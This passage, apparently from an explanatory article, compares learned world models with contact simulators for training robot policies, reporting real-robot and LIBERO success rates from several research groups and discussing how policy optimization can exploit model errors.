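They then moved a bowl outside the range of positions in the training data and ran an existing policy on it. The policy failed in all 25 attempts in the LIBERO simulator. The original world model predicted 36 per cent success, and the corrected one predicted 4 per cent. Nobody had optimized that policy against either model, so optimization did not cause the overestimate.

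All three projects tested their policies on real robots:

| Project and robot | Success before | Success after | Trials per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, Franka arm | 51% | 80% | 90 |
| Jiang and colleagues, Piper arm | 16% | 29% | 90 |
| Liu and colleagues, two-armed robot | 31% | 51% | 200 |
| Chen and colleagues, G1 humanoid | 68% | 80% | 40 |

Chen and colleagues' improvement was five extra successes in 40 trials, which could easily be luck. The other gains are more convincing. Liu and colleagues also trained a policy in the uncorrected world model, and it succeeded in 39 per cent of trials. A gap as large as the one between 39 and 51 per cent would arise by chance alone less than 2 per cent of the time.

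### Learned models compared with contact simulators

Neither contact simulators nor learned video models have a uniform error bound, and Jiang and colleagues say they have no bound on the regret of their policies. Some contact simulators guarantee that the motion is unique and that contact adds no energy, but a video model may not keep track of which objects exist. In one of Amigo and colleagues' tests, the smaller model repeatedly generated a cube where there was none.

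Errors in a contact simulator are easier to predict than errors in a learned world model. An engineer can work out from the simulator's equations how far a sliding block will hover, or how fast a held object will slip, before running a simulation. With a world model, an engineer can expect errors around contacts and in situations unlike the training data, but can find specific ones, such as a lifting pose that attracts boxes, only by searching for them.

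Learned models are easier to repair than contact simulators. Amigo and colleagues corrected their model with recordings of the failed attempts, without needing to know why the box jumped. New data can also adjust a contact simulator's parameters, but they can't replace a wrong equation. Somebody has to find the fault and change the code, as with the PhysX threshold for small triangles.

However, a correction to the code applies to every task, while retraining mainly improves predictions near the new data. Retraining can also make other things worse, as in the earlier audit of a four-legged robot's learned simulator.

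### Effects that physics engines leave out

No one has to write down the physics for a learned world model. Amigo and colleagues mention bags of gravel, the pull-tab of a drinks can and the folding of a T-shirt as things that physics engines simulate poorly or only with heavy computation. A world model can learn such effects from recordings, along with motor delays and the appearance of the scene. Within the range of its training data, it may therefore avoid some of the model-form errors that limit contact simulators.

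The evidence for this advantage is still thin. The hardware comparisons by Amigo and colleagues don't include a policy trained in a physics engine. The clearest test on a soft object is Jiang and colleagues' towel-folding task, where training in the world model raised one policy's success rate from 10 to 20 per cent and another's from 20 to 30 per cent.

Training a policy in a learned world model can work nearly as well as training it in the simulator the model imitates. On three LIBERO tasks, Liu and colleagues raised average success from 53 to 90 per cent by training in their corrected world model, close to what they achieved by training directly in the LIBERO simulator.

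### Success rates and stronger optimization

A success rate describes one policy after a certain amount of training. Jiang, Liu and Chen and their colleagues all started from policies trained to imitate demonstrations, so early training stayed fairly close to recorded behaviour. In their benchmark tests, Chen and colleagues stopped after 200 training steps. A longer or more exploratory search in the same model could find errors that these policies never encountered.

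A short search can miss a rare exploit that a longer one would find, such as the 50-point errors in the earlier example. Robot trials of the policy from the short search wouldn't reveal that exploit, and more trials would only measure that policy's success rate more precisely.

Tracking imagined and real success together as training continues is more informative. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the two drifted apart until the team retrained the model. When Liu and colleagues replayed imagined actions in the LIBERO simulator, the agreement between imagined rewards and simulated outcomes instead rose over 50 rounds of training, from 63 to 80 on a 100-point scale for the uncorrected model and from 70 to 86 for the corrected one. That measurement covers one task and one training run, and the agreement could still fall if training continued ten times as long.
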